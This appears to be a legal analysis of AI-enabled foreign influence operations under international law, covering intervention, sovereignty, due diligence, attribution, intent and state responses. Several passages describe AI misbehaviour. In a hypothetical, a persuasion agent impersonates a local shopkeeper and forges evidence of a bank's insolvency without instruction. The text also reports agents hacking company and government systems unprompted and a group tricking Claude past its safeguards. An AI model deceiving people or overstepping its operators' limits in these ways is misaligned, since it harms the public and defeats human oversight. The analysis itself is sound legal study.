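State A's best authority is the Nicaragua judgment, which found that even a trade embargo was not intervention. State B can reply that the United States was withholding its own aid and trade. Lipovský reports that some of the Tallinn experts distinguished a refusal to trade from "active technical measures" against another economy. Forging evidence of insolvency is certainly an active measure, but it is barely technical.

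Intention may decide the case. If State A's leaders wanted to bring down State B's government or force it to spend its reserves, they meant to take control of a matter reserved to State B. If they only wanted to profit from a bet on falling share prices, State B's claim of intervention is much weaker, even though it suffered the same harm. New Zealand allows intention to be inferred from an operation's effects, and timing could also be evidence. Launching the operation the night before State B's parliament votes on sanctions against State A would suggest a political motive, while large trades placed shortly before the lie appeared would suggest a financial one.

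### What AI changes

The definitions of coercion, like the tests for force, apply in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message, but Benincasa argues that AI makes the question urgent. Governments drafted their positions from 2019 onwards with bots, trolls and targeted advertising in mind, and AI now automates the content as well as the distribution. Benincasa wants democracies to specify which operations they consider coercive by their nature, methods or effects, while keeping some ambiguity. Holliday, in *Deepfakes and Democratic Erosion*, goes further and treats state-sponsored deepfakes that manipulate foreign elections as an emerging form of unlawful intervention. Holliday thinks the International Court of Justice's approach is a workable basis but needs coordinated international standards to supplement it.

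Holliday's argument is more convincing for some deepfakes than for others. If a fake video shows a candidate withdrawing the night before the vote, her supporters may believe they can no longer choose her. That comes close to removing her name from the ballot. A fake video of the same candidate insulting farmers gives voters a false reason to reject her, a tactic politicians have used against one another for centuries.

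Greater persuasive power does not make a message more coercive. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more information, as the experiments suggest, its influence looks more like argument than compulsion, at least when the information is true. Personal targeting added little to the persuasive effect, so it is also a weak basis for a legal distinction. Targeting matters more when an operator uses it to find one side's supporters and discourage only them from voting, because Germany already regards that kind of harm as potentially coercive.

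The legal relevance of scale is clearer. Governments that compare scale and effects, or require severe harm, have more reason to object to three million conversations than to a few hundred. But scale strengthens State B's case only for lawyers who already accept that covert persuasion can be coercive. Ohlin considers the resulting decisions voluntary, however many people make them.

The strongest case for treating AI differently is that it can influence people in secret. Corn defends open influence on the ground that the target state can answer it. A government can rebut a foreign broadcast because it can hear it, but nobody outside a private chat knows what needs answering. Intelligence services could always plant a false friend in one person's life, but only AI agents can do this to an electorate. State B might therefore lose the chance to reply to the whole campaign, not just to a few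 private conversations. A government could account for this without a new rule by treating the loss of any realistic chance to reply as evidence that the operation deprived the state of control.

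## Sovereignty and the duty to prevent harm

State B could avoid much of the argument about whether a lie can compel a voter if it could rely on a rule that doesn't require coercion. Most states that have stated a position treat sovereignty as such a rule. Denmark expressly said in its 2023 position, one of many that CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* reproduces, that a breach of sovereignty, unlike intervention, does not depend on coercion. To establish a breach of sovereignty, State B must instead show that the operation infringed its territory or interfered with the work of its government.

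### A rule or only a principle

All governments accept that sovereignty is the basis of the rules against force and intervention. They disagree about whether conduct that breaks neither rule can still be unlawful because it infringes sovereignty. *Study on International Norms for Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)* (Dias, 2023) notes that the United Kingdom thinks it cannot.

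Supporters of a rule of sovereignty cite the Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice found that unauthorised flights breached sovereignty. But those aircraft physically entered Nicaragua, and a message sent from abroad does not enter a country in the same way. In 2017, when scholars were debating the point, *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* found little state practice on how even the well-established rule against intervention applies online, so a separate rule of sovereignty had still less support.

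Governments have since strengthened the case for a rule. The African Union, Austria and the Czech Republic endorsed it in 2024. Thailand followed in 2025, and South Korea took a similar view, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. New Zealand's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) also accepts a standalone rule, but adds that more state practice is needed to define its precise boundaries.

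Britain has not joined them. During a discussion of international law in July 2026, at the first full session of the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, the British delegate listed the subjects on which Britain had published detailed views. The list included intervention, countermeasures and force, but the delegate did not mention sovereignty (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

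### Rule 4 and its two bases

Rule 4 of the 2017 Tallinn Manual forbids states to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. A violation can rest on either of two bases:

- The operation infringes the target's territorial integrity. Physical damage and injury are the clearest examples, and many governments add serious loss of function.
- The operation interferes with, or usurps, the target's inherently governmental functions. A state interferes when it hinders the other government's work, and usurps when it does that work itself, for instance by running a police investigation on foreign soil.

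Governments disagree about how much harm the territorial basis requires. The African Union considers any unauthorised access by one state to computer infrastructure in another a violation of sovereignty, however harmless. It rejects a minimum level of harm because it fears powerful states would abuse one. Canada, the Czech Republic and New Zealand look for significant harmful effects. New Zealand also considers the operation's objective and the nature of its target.

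The African Union's test looks stricter on the attacker, but New Zealand's is more useful against an operation that consists only of words. State A's agents used accounts open to anyone, so they gained no unauthorised access. New Zealand looks at the harm the operation caused in the target's territory, and it evidently counts disinformation as cyber activity, since one of its examples of intervention is a disinformation campaign against public health measures. France goes further by treating "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" as a breach if a foreign state is responsible. Taken literally, that would cover an embassy's social media post, though France says it assesses gravity case by case.

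On the second basis, the Tallinn experts could not define "inherently governmental functions", but CCDCOE reports that they agreed that conducting elections is one. Canada's list of such functions includes health care, law enforcement, tax collection, national defence and the administration of elections. In Canada's view, a violation requires significant harmful effects on the function, but no damage to any computer.

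### Polling dates, consultations and propaganda

Suppose State A's agents tell 200,000 voters that the referendum is on Thursday when it is on Wednesday. Telling people when to vote is part of running a referendum, and the lie defeats that service for everyone who believes it. A Canadian lawyer would probably find a breach if many people missed the vote. Danish and Czech lawyers would ask whether the operation interfered with data or services needed to run the referendum. State A would have a weak defence in saying that the official website showed the right date and the polling stations opened on time. A service that exists to inform voters has failed if many of them miss the vote because they have the wrong date. The defence would be weaker still if the agents had altered the website.

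A public consultation is harder to classify. State B's ministry might invite comments on a draft pesticide law and receive 500,000 from State A's agents under invented names. In a similar domestic case, New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 American consultation on internet regulation were fake. Making law is plainly a governmental function, but officials can usually disregard the comments they receive. State B's claim is strongest if its law obliges the ministry to consider every comment and the volume makes that impossible. If the fake comments only mislead the ministry about public opinion, the operation looks more like lobbying under a false name.

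According to CCDCOE, even blocking an electoral commission's website is only "maybe" a breach, depending on whether the website is essential to the election. A ministry that could extend its deadline and filter out the fake comments would have a weaker claim than the commission.

General propaganda is an easier case. CCDCOE finds that a foreign state does not violate sovereignty by spreading "alternative facts" about candidates, because mere propaganda does not interfere with governmental functions. Ohlin (2021) also considers it inaccurate to describe Russia's hacking during the 2016 American election as usurping such a function. A government organises an election, but citizens decide how to vote, so a foreign state that persuades them has not taken over a governmental function.

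Dias takes a wider view and gives electoral misinformation and disinformation as examples of interference with governmental functions. Costa Rica likewise refers to operations that interfere with democratic processes such as elections. These descriptions need some limit, or one false story about a candidate, aired by a foreign state broadcaster, could count as a breach.

### The two test cases

The persuasion case falls between the cases of propaganda and a false polling date. If the agents lied about how or when to vote, State B has a good claim under the second basis. If they only argued about the referendum question, State B could cite Dias, Costa Rica and Germany. Germany accepts that foreign interference in the conduct of elections may breach sovereignty "under certain circumstances", but does not specify them. Removing the coercion requirement therefore helps State B less than it might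 expect. State A can no longer argue that voters remained free, but it can still argue that the government ran the vote without disruption.

The market case is stronger, at least under the Canadian and New Zealand tests. A run on the largest bank is a significant harmful effect on State B's territory, and Canada expressly considers disruption of economic activities. The Czech position might not cover the run, because its example of economic harm involves damaged or disrupted infrastructure and the bank's computers kept working. The second basis adds little, since running a private bank is not a governmental function, though State B could argue that the panic disrupted the central bank's work.

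Lethal medical advice is the clearest violation of the three operations, because it causes physical harm on State B's territory.

Some governments would protect much more than territory and public services. In its 2021 position, China said states should not use information technology to undermine one another's political, economic and social stability. In July 2026 China added a principle of "digital sovereignty", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). State B could easily argue that the 2021 language covers both test cases, since it is about as broad as the 2009 definition of information war.

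### Due diligence

State A may have hired a marketing firm in State C, which ran the agents on a model supplied by an AI company there. Even if State B cannot prove State A's role, it may have a claim against State C for failing to stop the operation. That claim depends on due diligence, a state's asserted duty to take reasonable steps to prevent activity on its territory from seriously harming other states.

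The duty to prevent harm rests mainly on the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The Court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. Under the Court's reasoning, a state breaks international law if it knows that someone is using its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States" and lets them continue.

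Governments that apply this duty online generally say it arises when a state knows of an operation from or through its territory that violates another state's rights and has serious consequences. The state must then do what is reasonable with the means it has. It doesn't breach the duty merely because the operation succeeds.

CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists twelve states that treat the duty as binding, including Australia, France, Germany and Japan, and reproduces similar positions from others. Some important governments disagree.

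| Government | Is the duty binding online? | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | The state is, or should be, aware |
| Norway (2021) | Yes | The state knew or should have known |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes | "Ought to have been aware" can be enough |
| African Union (2024) | Yes | The state knew or should have known, given its resources |
| Canada (2022) | Speaks of what states are "expected" to do | Knowledge of the activity |
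| New Zealand (2025) | Not yet convinced | Actual knowledge only, if the duty exists |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No, only a voluntary norm | Not specified |
| Israel (2020) | No, only a voluntary norm | Not specified |

The United States also said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty to prevent harm. This position matters for AI because several of the largest AI companies are American.

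The sceptics point out that UN reports have used cautious language. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) says a UN expert group recognised only "certain expectations regarding due diligence" in its 2012–13 talks. The British government argues that states would not have called the later UN standard a non-binding norm if a binding rule already existed. Dias replies that no due diligence rule is limited to a particular technology, so no special cyber version is needed. This argument is persuasive for anyone who reads *Corfu Channel* as a general rule, but it doesn't show that Britain or the United States has accepted that reading.

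Israel raises the more practical objection that due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where a state can supervise a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. But a commercial AI model is easier to supervise than most of cyberspace, since one company can identify a customer and cut off access. The objection is stronger for a model that anyone can download, because neither its developer nor the developer's government can switch off the copies.

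### What State C must know and do

State B can remove most doubt about whether State C knows of the operation by sending it credible evidence. New Zealand doubts that there is a binding duty, but it expects a notified state to respond in proportion to its capacity. South Africa told the UN session in July 2026 that a notified state must take reasonable steps.

If no one has notified State C, the outcome may depend on which standard of knowledge applies. Suppose an AI company publishes a report naming the marketing firm. Under Norway's position, one could argue that State C should have known about the campaign, while New Zealand would require proof that it did know. If only the company's investigators have noticed the campaign, their knowledge does not automatically count as the government's, so a state could avoid the duty by never asking its AI companies what they find.

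Luo (2026) proposes closing that gap through national regulation. Governments could require infrastructure providers to identify customers, keep records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. The duties would depend on the severity and likelihood of harm and on how much control the provider has. Luo doesn't argue that international law imposes a general duty on the companies.

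After a credible warning, State C could investigate the marketing firm, order the AI company to preserve its records and suspend the firm's access, and share its findings with State B. The Netherlands says it may ask another country to shut down servers used against it even if no one has shown that a state is responsible. But State C does not have to read every conversation to look for abuse. Norway, Ireland, Costa Rica and New Zealand reject a general duty to monitor.

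State B also has to show that the operation violated its rights, so it faces the same difficulties over sovereignty and intervention as before. If honest arguments under false names breach neither rule, State C has no duty under *Corfu Channel* to stop them. Private operators complicate the claim further, because governments and scholars disagree about whether a non-state actor can violate sovereignty. Norway nevertheless gives election interference as an example of an operation for which the host state may be responsible, and Costa Rica says the duty covers electoral interference by private actors.

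A second duty, the no-harm principle, might avoid this problem. It requires states to take appropriate measures against significant harm to people, property or territory abroad, even when the activity causing it is lawful. The poisonings would clearly qualify. The bank run would qualify only if the principle covers non-physical harm. Dias and Costa Rica accept that it does, though Dias acknowledges that this is unsettled. State B would struggle to rely on the principle in the persuasion case, because a changed referendum result harms no identifiable person or property.

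### Freedom of opinion and expression

State C cannot use due diligence as an excuse for censorship. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions without interference and to seek, receive and impart information across borders. States may restrict expression, but not the right to hold an opinion. Any restriction must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as protecting national security or public health.

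Several governments include this limit in their positions. The Czech Republic says the measures a state takes to meet its due diligence obligation must comply with human rights law, and Austria says states must not use sovereignty as a pretext for violating freedom of expression. If State B asked State C to close a newspaper run by exiles because its reporting might influence the referendum, State C should refuse.

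Fake accounts are easier to act against. At the UN session, Portugal accepted that states may combat disinformation campaigns by identifying "artificial behavior", but it insisted that they also protect anonymous expression. State C could therefore suspend thousands of agents that one firm operates under invented identities without deciding whether their arguments were true. It should be more careful with a real citizen who repeats those arguments, or who uses an AI system to write an anonymous post.

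Deleting content requires stronger reasons. A false polling date is easy to check and can cause someone to miss the vote, so a narrow order to remove it may well be proportionate. A claim that the referendum would ruin the economy is a prediction that voters are entitled to hear and dispute, even if a foreign government paid for it.

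## Attribution and intent when AI systems do the work

The two test cases assume State A's role, which a real government could not do. An operation crosses none of the legal thresholds unless the conduct is attributable to a state. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* makes this point about the prohibition of force, which does not otherwise cover non-state actors. *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* (Bayer, 2025) imagines a foreign billionaire who funds an extremist party and uses his own social media platform to spread disinformation for it. If such a person had run the operation in the persuasion case alone, State B might prosecute him, or complain that his home state had failed in its due diligence, but it could not accuse State A of intervention.

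### The routes to a state

The rules on attribution come from articles that the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. The table applies four of the articles to a marketing firm hired by State A's information ministry, a group of patriotic volunteers, and an AI agent that the ministry's own staff run.

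| Route | Marketing firm | Patriotic volunteers | Ministry's AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | Only if the firm is completely dependent on the state | No | Yes, because an organ deploys it |
| Legal power to exercise governmental authority (Article 5) | Only if State A's law gives the firm a public function that includes the campaign | No | Not needed |
| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | Yes, if the ministry ordered or controlled the campaign | Only if officials told them what to do or controlled them | Not needed |
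| Acknowledgement and adoption (Article 11) | Only if State A later claims the campaign as its own | Only if State A later claims the campaign as its own | Not needed |

State B will rarely be able to rely on Article 5, which is meant for bodies such as a private company that runs a prison. Few countries have a law that empowers a marketing firm to deceive foreigners.

Article 8 is the usual basis for attributing a contractor's conduct to a state, but how much control it requires is disputed. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the contras' own abuses to the United States because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in question, although it had supported the contras and helped select targets. The Court kept that test in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide and rejected the looser "overall control" test that the UN tribunal for the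 former Yugoslavia had applied to organised armed groups. State A is therefore not responsible for the firm's campaign merely because the ministry is the firm's largest customer. But a written brief telling the firm to pose as citizens and swing the referendum would be an instruction, so State B would not also have to prove control.

Governments seldom obtain such a brief, but the United States came close in 2024. That September the Justice Department seized 32 internet domains used by Doppelganger, a campaign that imitated real newspapers' websites and placed some advertisements made with AI. The department's court filings quoted notes that the Social Design Agency, a Russian marketing company, kept of meetings with officials in Russia's presidential administration. The department said the company had worked under that office's "direction and control", which is nearly the wording of Article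 8.

A state is not responsible for volunteers who act on their own initiative. Schmitt (2020) makes this point about patriotic hackers in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*. State A could still take on responsibility afterwards. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran had become Iran's own act once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to continue it. Praise alone would not be enough. Once the referendum campaign is over, State A's leaders also have nothing to continue, so they would have to claim it openly, which they have strong reason to avoid.

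The AI agent should be the easiest case. Schmitt argues that an autonomous system is not an independent actor in law. People build it and decide to use it, and if those people work for the ministry, the operation is State A's. This is a better answer than the one some scholars have given, that a state is responsible for an autonomous machine only if it has direct and effective control over what the machine does, as though the machine were a hired militia.

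State A might reply that its staff had no authority to run the agent. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a government accused of hacking says that its soldiers were acting on their own, outside working hours. Under Article 7 of the ILC's articles, a state remains responsible when its officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. In 1929 an arbitral commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who had demanded money from a Frenchman and shot him when he did not pay, because they had used their rank and the means that came with it. An employee who runs the ministry's agents from its accounts after hours is in a similar position, but one who uses a personal chatbot subscription at home to argue with foreigners is probably acting privately.

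### Three meanings of attribution, and how much proof

Governments use "attribution" to mean three things, which the Dutch government distinguished in 2019. Technical attribution identifies the machines, accounts and people behind an operation. Political attribution is a decision to name a culprit, with or without legal consequences. Legal attribution holds a state responsible for a breach of international law.

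A government can make a technical, political or legal attribution without making the others. American prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency in 2018 over its fake accounts in the 2016 election. Bayer describes the agency as privately owned but in effect controlled by the Russian state. The prosecutors did not need to prove state control, and a federal judge observed in 2019 that the indictment alleged only private conduct by private actors. Later that year the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agency had acted at the Kremlin's direction. The prosecutors made a technical attribution and the senators a political one, but neither was a legal claim against Russia.

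International law has no single standard of proof for attributing an operation to a state. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that each state judges the facts for itself and must act reasonably, but need not be absolutely certain. The Dutch government says the proof needed depends on how serious the breach and the intended response are. Britain says it has no legal duty to publish its evidence. UN expert groups that included American, Russian and Chinese members agreed only that accusations "should be substantiated".

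Judges have required stronger proof. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States blamed Iran for a mine that had damaged an American warship in 1988. It showed that other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching those of Iranian mines. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". State B might therefore be confident enough to accuse State A and still lose in court. The earlier *Corfu Channel* ruling would help State B, because it allowed a victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the direct proof lies in territory that the other state controls, provided the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The ministry's instructions to its staff would be direct proof of this kind.

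### What AI does to the evidence

Most of the difficulty in establishing attribution and intent predates AI. Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), which covers sabotage but not influence operations, traces slow and uncertain attribution to the anonymity of cyberspace. It adds that AI may further obscure intent and attribution when an operation's effects are gradual and subtle. An influence campaign conducted through private conversations would probably have such effects.

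AI also makes several traditional clues less useful. Investigators used to learn something from an operator's software, but a commercial model has customers in almost every country, so knowing that an operator used one does little to identify the operator. Investigators also looked for grammatical mistakes typical of speakers of a particular language, but a model will correct those. An operator could also ask a model to copy a rival intelligence service's style, just as the MEK network used one to copy an activist's style.

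False flags, operations designed to look like someone else's, used to take skill. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted traces in their software that pointed to North Korea, but Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. To disguise an influence operation, its operators only need to imitate someone else's language and habits, without forging complicated software.

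AI can make attribution harder by making it easy for one state to imitate another's campaigns. Suppose State B thinks State A and State C are equally likely to be behind a campaign, and its analysts find phrases in it that appear in 80% of State C's campaigns but only 2% of State A's. The odds that State C is responsible are 0.80 to 0.02, or 40 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. If State A now uses AI to imitate State C in half of its campaigns, the odds fall to 0.80 to 0.50 and the probability to about 62%, so the phrases lose most of their value as evidence. A government that kept using the old figures might accuse the wrong country, which could lead to war.

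AI companies' records can make attribution easier. An operator has to tell a commercial model what to do, so the provider may hold the instructions in the operator's own words, along with account details and times. *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), a Lieber Institute report on an expert workshop, describes Anthropic's November 2025 account of an alleged Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic could describe how the group tricked Claude into bypassing its safeguards, and how the model then stole passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. That was espionage, but a persuasion campaign run on a commercial model would leave similar records. The Dark Clark operators' reports to their superior come close to the evidence of a chain of command that Article 8 requires.

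A provider's records can link a campaign to an account, and perhaps the account to a company, but State B still has to link the company to a ministry. Providers usually publish their conclusions and a few examples, not the full logs that a court would want to examine. An operator who expects to be caught could also mislead investigators by writing prompts in another country's language and mentioning an invented general. If State A runs its own model, no outside provider will have any logs.

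### Whether a breach requires intent

If State B proves that the ministry ran the agent, State A may still say that nobody there intended what happened. According to the ILC's commentary, which Schmitt quotes, this defence has no general answer because only some rules require intention.

Intervention requires intent, but Schmitt finds that a violation of sovereignty does not. If a state sends an autonomous program to map a foreign network and the program damages it, the state has violated sovereignty even if it could not have foreseen the damage. He reasons that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sensible it is for that state, rather than the victim, to bear the consequences of mistakes.

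Whether a use of force requires intent is disputed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) reports that most writers on the subject require it, and distinguishes three versions of the requirement. In one hypothetical case, State A's AI agent sends a false bomb warning to a stadium in State C instead of the one in State B that its operators had chosen, and people die in the crush.

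- Under specific intent, State A must have meant to hit the target it hit, so there is no breach.
- Under hostile intent, which most of these writers favour, State A must have meant to use force against the state that suffered it. State C therefore has no claim, although State A would have breached the rule if the agent had picked the wrong stadium in State B.
- Under general intent, it is enough that State A meant to use force against someone, so State C has a claim.

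Buchan rejects all three and argues that a state is responsible for the forcible effects it causes, whatever it intended. Supporters of hostile intent rely heavily on an incident in May 1999, when American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China protested that the United States had violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law, but did not expressly allege an unlawful use of force. Buchan points out that China also called the bombing a transgression of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. The evidence is thin on both sides, and China's words fit a complaint about its embassy as well as one about force.

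The national positions on cyber operations give Buchan better support. None published so far makes intent a condition, and the "or" in Australia and New Zealand's phrase "intended or reasonably expected" is hard to reconcile with a strict intent requirement. But under that wording, State A has a defence if nobody could reasonably have expected the harm. Buchan treats foreseeability as a question of causation, not fault.

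Intent may matter more for self-defence, which requires an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice noted that the United States had not shown that certain attacks were aimed specifically at it. A government could therefore accept Buchan's view of force and still doubt that an accident can be an armed attack.

### When the agent chooses the means

AI agents already do things nobody asked them to do. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem lists several incidents from that year. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and others took over a German website and made it a bulletin board for AI agents. Another OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions. These agents belonged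 to companies, but van Benthem asks what would follow if a state's own defensive system mounted such an operation without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Van Benthem also asks whether the rules protecting sovereignty contain any element of intent.

Marques, a law researcher at Leeds Beckett University, addressed a similar problem in March 2026. He argues that responsibility should depend on effects, causation and what was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system, because investigators may never be able to reconstruct anyone's intention from an opaque model. If a state deploys a system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, he would treat harm from the system's predictable behaviour as foreseeable.

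Schmitt, Buchan and Marques agree that a state cannot escape responsibility by blaming its software. Marques would hold the state responsible only for reasonably foreseeable consequences, while Schmitt would find a violation of sovereignty even if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Careful testing could help State A under Marques's approach, but Buchan says the test of reasonable expectation does not depend on whether the state took reasonable measures to prevent the harm.

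Suppose State A wants a currency union with State B, and its ministry tells an AI agent to "improve opinion of our policy" there. The agent learns that people trust it more when it claims to be a local shopkeeper, so it poses as one. It also learns that support for the union rises when people distrust their own banks, so it forges evidence that State B's largest bank is insolvent, and a run on the bank follows. Nobody at the ministry had suggested either tactic.

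Both tactics are attributable to State A because a state organ ran the agent. The deception was also foreseeable. In the experiments, greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy, so a ministry that rewards an agent only for changing minds should expect it to lie. It is harder to show that the bank run was foreseeable. After the incidents of 2026, every government had notice that agents may exceed their instructions, but those incidents did not make this particular panic predictable. It would have been predictable if test records showed that the agent had already tried financial rumours.

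On Schmitt's view, the run violates State B's sovereignty whether or not anyone expected it, as long as its effects are serious enough. A claim of intervention would probably fail, because the ministry wanted to persuade people, not to deprive State B of control over a decision. That would change if officials read the transcripts, saw what the agent was doing and let it continue. Buchan would not call the run a use of force, because he thinks economic harm falls outside Article 2(4). A British lawyer who recognises no separate rule of sovereignty might therefore find that State A had broken no rule.

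If every breach required intent, governments would have a reason to give their agents vague goals and avoid reading the logs. They can already avoid some responsibility by hiring contractors. According to the ILC's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If the same agent, with the same instruction, had run on the marketing firm's computers instead of the ministry's, State B would have to show that the forgery was incidental to the firm's task and did not clearly go beyond it, or that the ministry effectively controlled the operation. Otherwise, State A might not be responsible for the bank run.

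## What a targeted state may do, and what states have done

The less a response intrudes on State A's legal rights, the less State B has to prove before using it. State B may expel an ambassador on mere suspicion, but if it disables State A's servers, it will normally need to show that State A broke a rule first. Governments' public responses to influence operations have mostly been of the milder kind, which they can take without settling the legal questions.

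### Retorsion

State B can respond with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful, even if the operation broke no rule. In its 2026 position paper, the Government of Slovenia gives the example of limiting another state's access to servers in Slovenia. State B could likewise cut off State A's agents, and expel its diplomats without giving reasons. It could not search State A's embassy for evidence, because diplomatic law protects the building.

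The mildest response is to expose the operation publicly. In August 2026 a French government report accused Russia of interfering in elections. In *'Crude Anti-Russian Propaganda'* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman called the accusation an "anti-Russian fabrication". Exposure can work even if the accused state denies involvement. If it comes before the vote, people can question who is behind the messages they see, which a later sanction can't achieve.

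Because retorsion has no conditions, the accused state can use it too. Around the start of December 2026, someone published a forged transcript of a phone call between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to InternetUA's *Росія готує масштабну кампанію дезінформації в Європі перед виборами 2027 року* (2026), Russian officials spread the forgery, and the Kremlin's spokesman cited it as a reason to keep Europe out of talks on ending the war in Ukraine. Britain and France jointly condemned the episode, and Russia summoned both countries' ambassadors.

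The best-known retorsion measures followed the 2016 American election. On 29 December President Barack Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds in Maryland and New York, and sanctioned nine people and organisations, including Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. He imposed the sanctions more for the theft and release of emails than for the fake accounts. The US Treasury did not sanction the Internet Research Agency over its part in the election until March 2018.

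Russia protested that closing the compounds violated diplomatic law. If the buildings had diplomatic protection and the United States infringed it, the closures were not retorsion. The United States could not have defended them as countermeasures either, since a state taking countermeasures must still respect the inviolability of diplomatic premises.

Sanctions have since become the usual response. Delerue (2025) notes in *States’ Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that lawyers often consider sanctions over cyber operations lawful and therefore classify them as retorsion. This is easiest to accept for a travel ban or a freeze on a private person's bank account. If State B seized State A's central bank reserves or broke a trade agreement, it would probably need a further justification.

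On 16 November 2026 the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the company behind the Doppelganger campaign, along with 24 of its staff and six pro-Kremlin commentators. The EU had already sanctioned the agency in 2023 over the war in Ukraine (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). The new listing falls under rules for operations against the EU itself, which would also let the EU ban transactions involving infrastructure such as servers. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the employees.

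Earlier in the year the EU's targets included an influencer, a public relations specialist and a bishop, according to Euronews' *An influencer and a bishop among EU-sanctioned pro-Russian actors* (2026). Punishing people for what they publish raises a free-expression issue that expelling a spy does not. In July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on the Russian state broadcaster RT France, but it relied heavily on the channel's links to the Russian state and its support for the invasion of Ukraine, so a commentator who merely agrees with Russia would have a better case against sanctions.

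Governments also respond to several kinds of conduct with one package of measures, so it is hard to tell how they view influence operations alone. On 13 July 2026 Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, including GRU leaders, for what it called "destructive cyber and hybrid operations", according to The Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026). CBS News' *France to summon Russia's ambassador over "sabotage and espionage"* (2026) reports that the EU announced sanctions at the same time. Sabotage and hacking alone would have justified most of these sanctions.

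### Measures at home

A state can also respond under its own constitution and criminal law. It doesn't have to show that another state broke international law, or even that another state was involved. These measures may harm its own citizens, who can lose a vote, a candidate or a source of news.

Romania went furthest by annulling a presidential election. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with little support in earlier polls, won the first round with about 23% of the vote. The constitutional court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports describing a coordinated campaign on TikTok and some 25,000 accounts that became very active shortly before the vote. On 6 December the court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared campaign funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI.

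The court applied Romanian law and did not hold Russia responsible for breaching international law, so it avoided the problem of attribution. But the facts were unclear. Romanian journalists later reported, citing tax investigators, that the mainstream National Liberal Party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up promoting Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that a court should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the new election that May, which Nicușor Dan won.

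Moldova is the closest real example of the persuasion case. In October 2024, 50.35% of its voters supported making EU membership a constitutional goal. The police said that a Russian-backed network had paid more than 130,000 people to influence that referendum and the presidential election. Bribery is easier to trace than persuasion, but the referendum was close enough that either could have changed the result.

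Moldova tried to prevent interference in its September 2025 parliamentary election rather than repair the effects afterwards. Police carried out about 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for unrest, and the electoral commission excluded two pro-Russian parties in the last days of the campaign. The governing pro-European party won a majority, but nobody knows what would have happened without these measures. International observers criticised the late exclusions, which left the parties little chance of an effective appeal.

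A less democratic government can use the same argument against its opponents. In July 2026 a commission of Russia's upper house accused Western countries of using AI and other methods to destabilise the coming parliamentary election. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Совфеде рассказали о попытках Запада вмешаться в выборы с помощью ИИ* (2026) quotes the commission's chairman as saying that the organisers were relying mainly on "foreign agents, extremists and other traitors". Russia applies the legal label "foreign agent" to many journalists and domestic critics.

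In the persuasion case, a new referendum would probably help State B more than a countermeasure, which can only put pressure on State A.

### The conditions for a countermeasure

State B needs a countermeasure when the useful response would itself breach State A's rights, for example by disabling the servers that run its agents. The main conditions come from the International Law Commission's articles, and Slovenia repeats most of them:

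- State A must have committed a breach that is attributable to it. If State B is wrong about this, its own response is unlawful, even if the mistake was honest.
- State B must aim to make State A meet its obligations, and may not act simply to punish it.
- State B must first call on State A to comply and normally announce its decision to act. It may take urgent steps without waiting.
- The response must be in proportion to the injury, taking account of how serious the breach was and which rights it affected.
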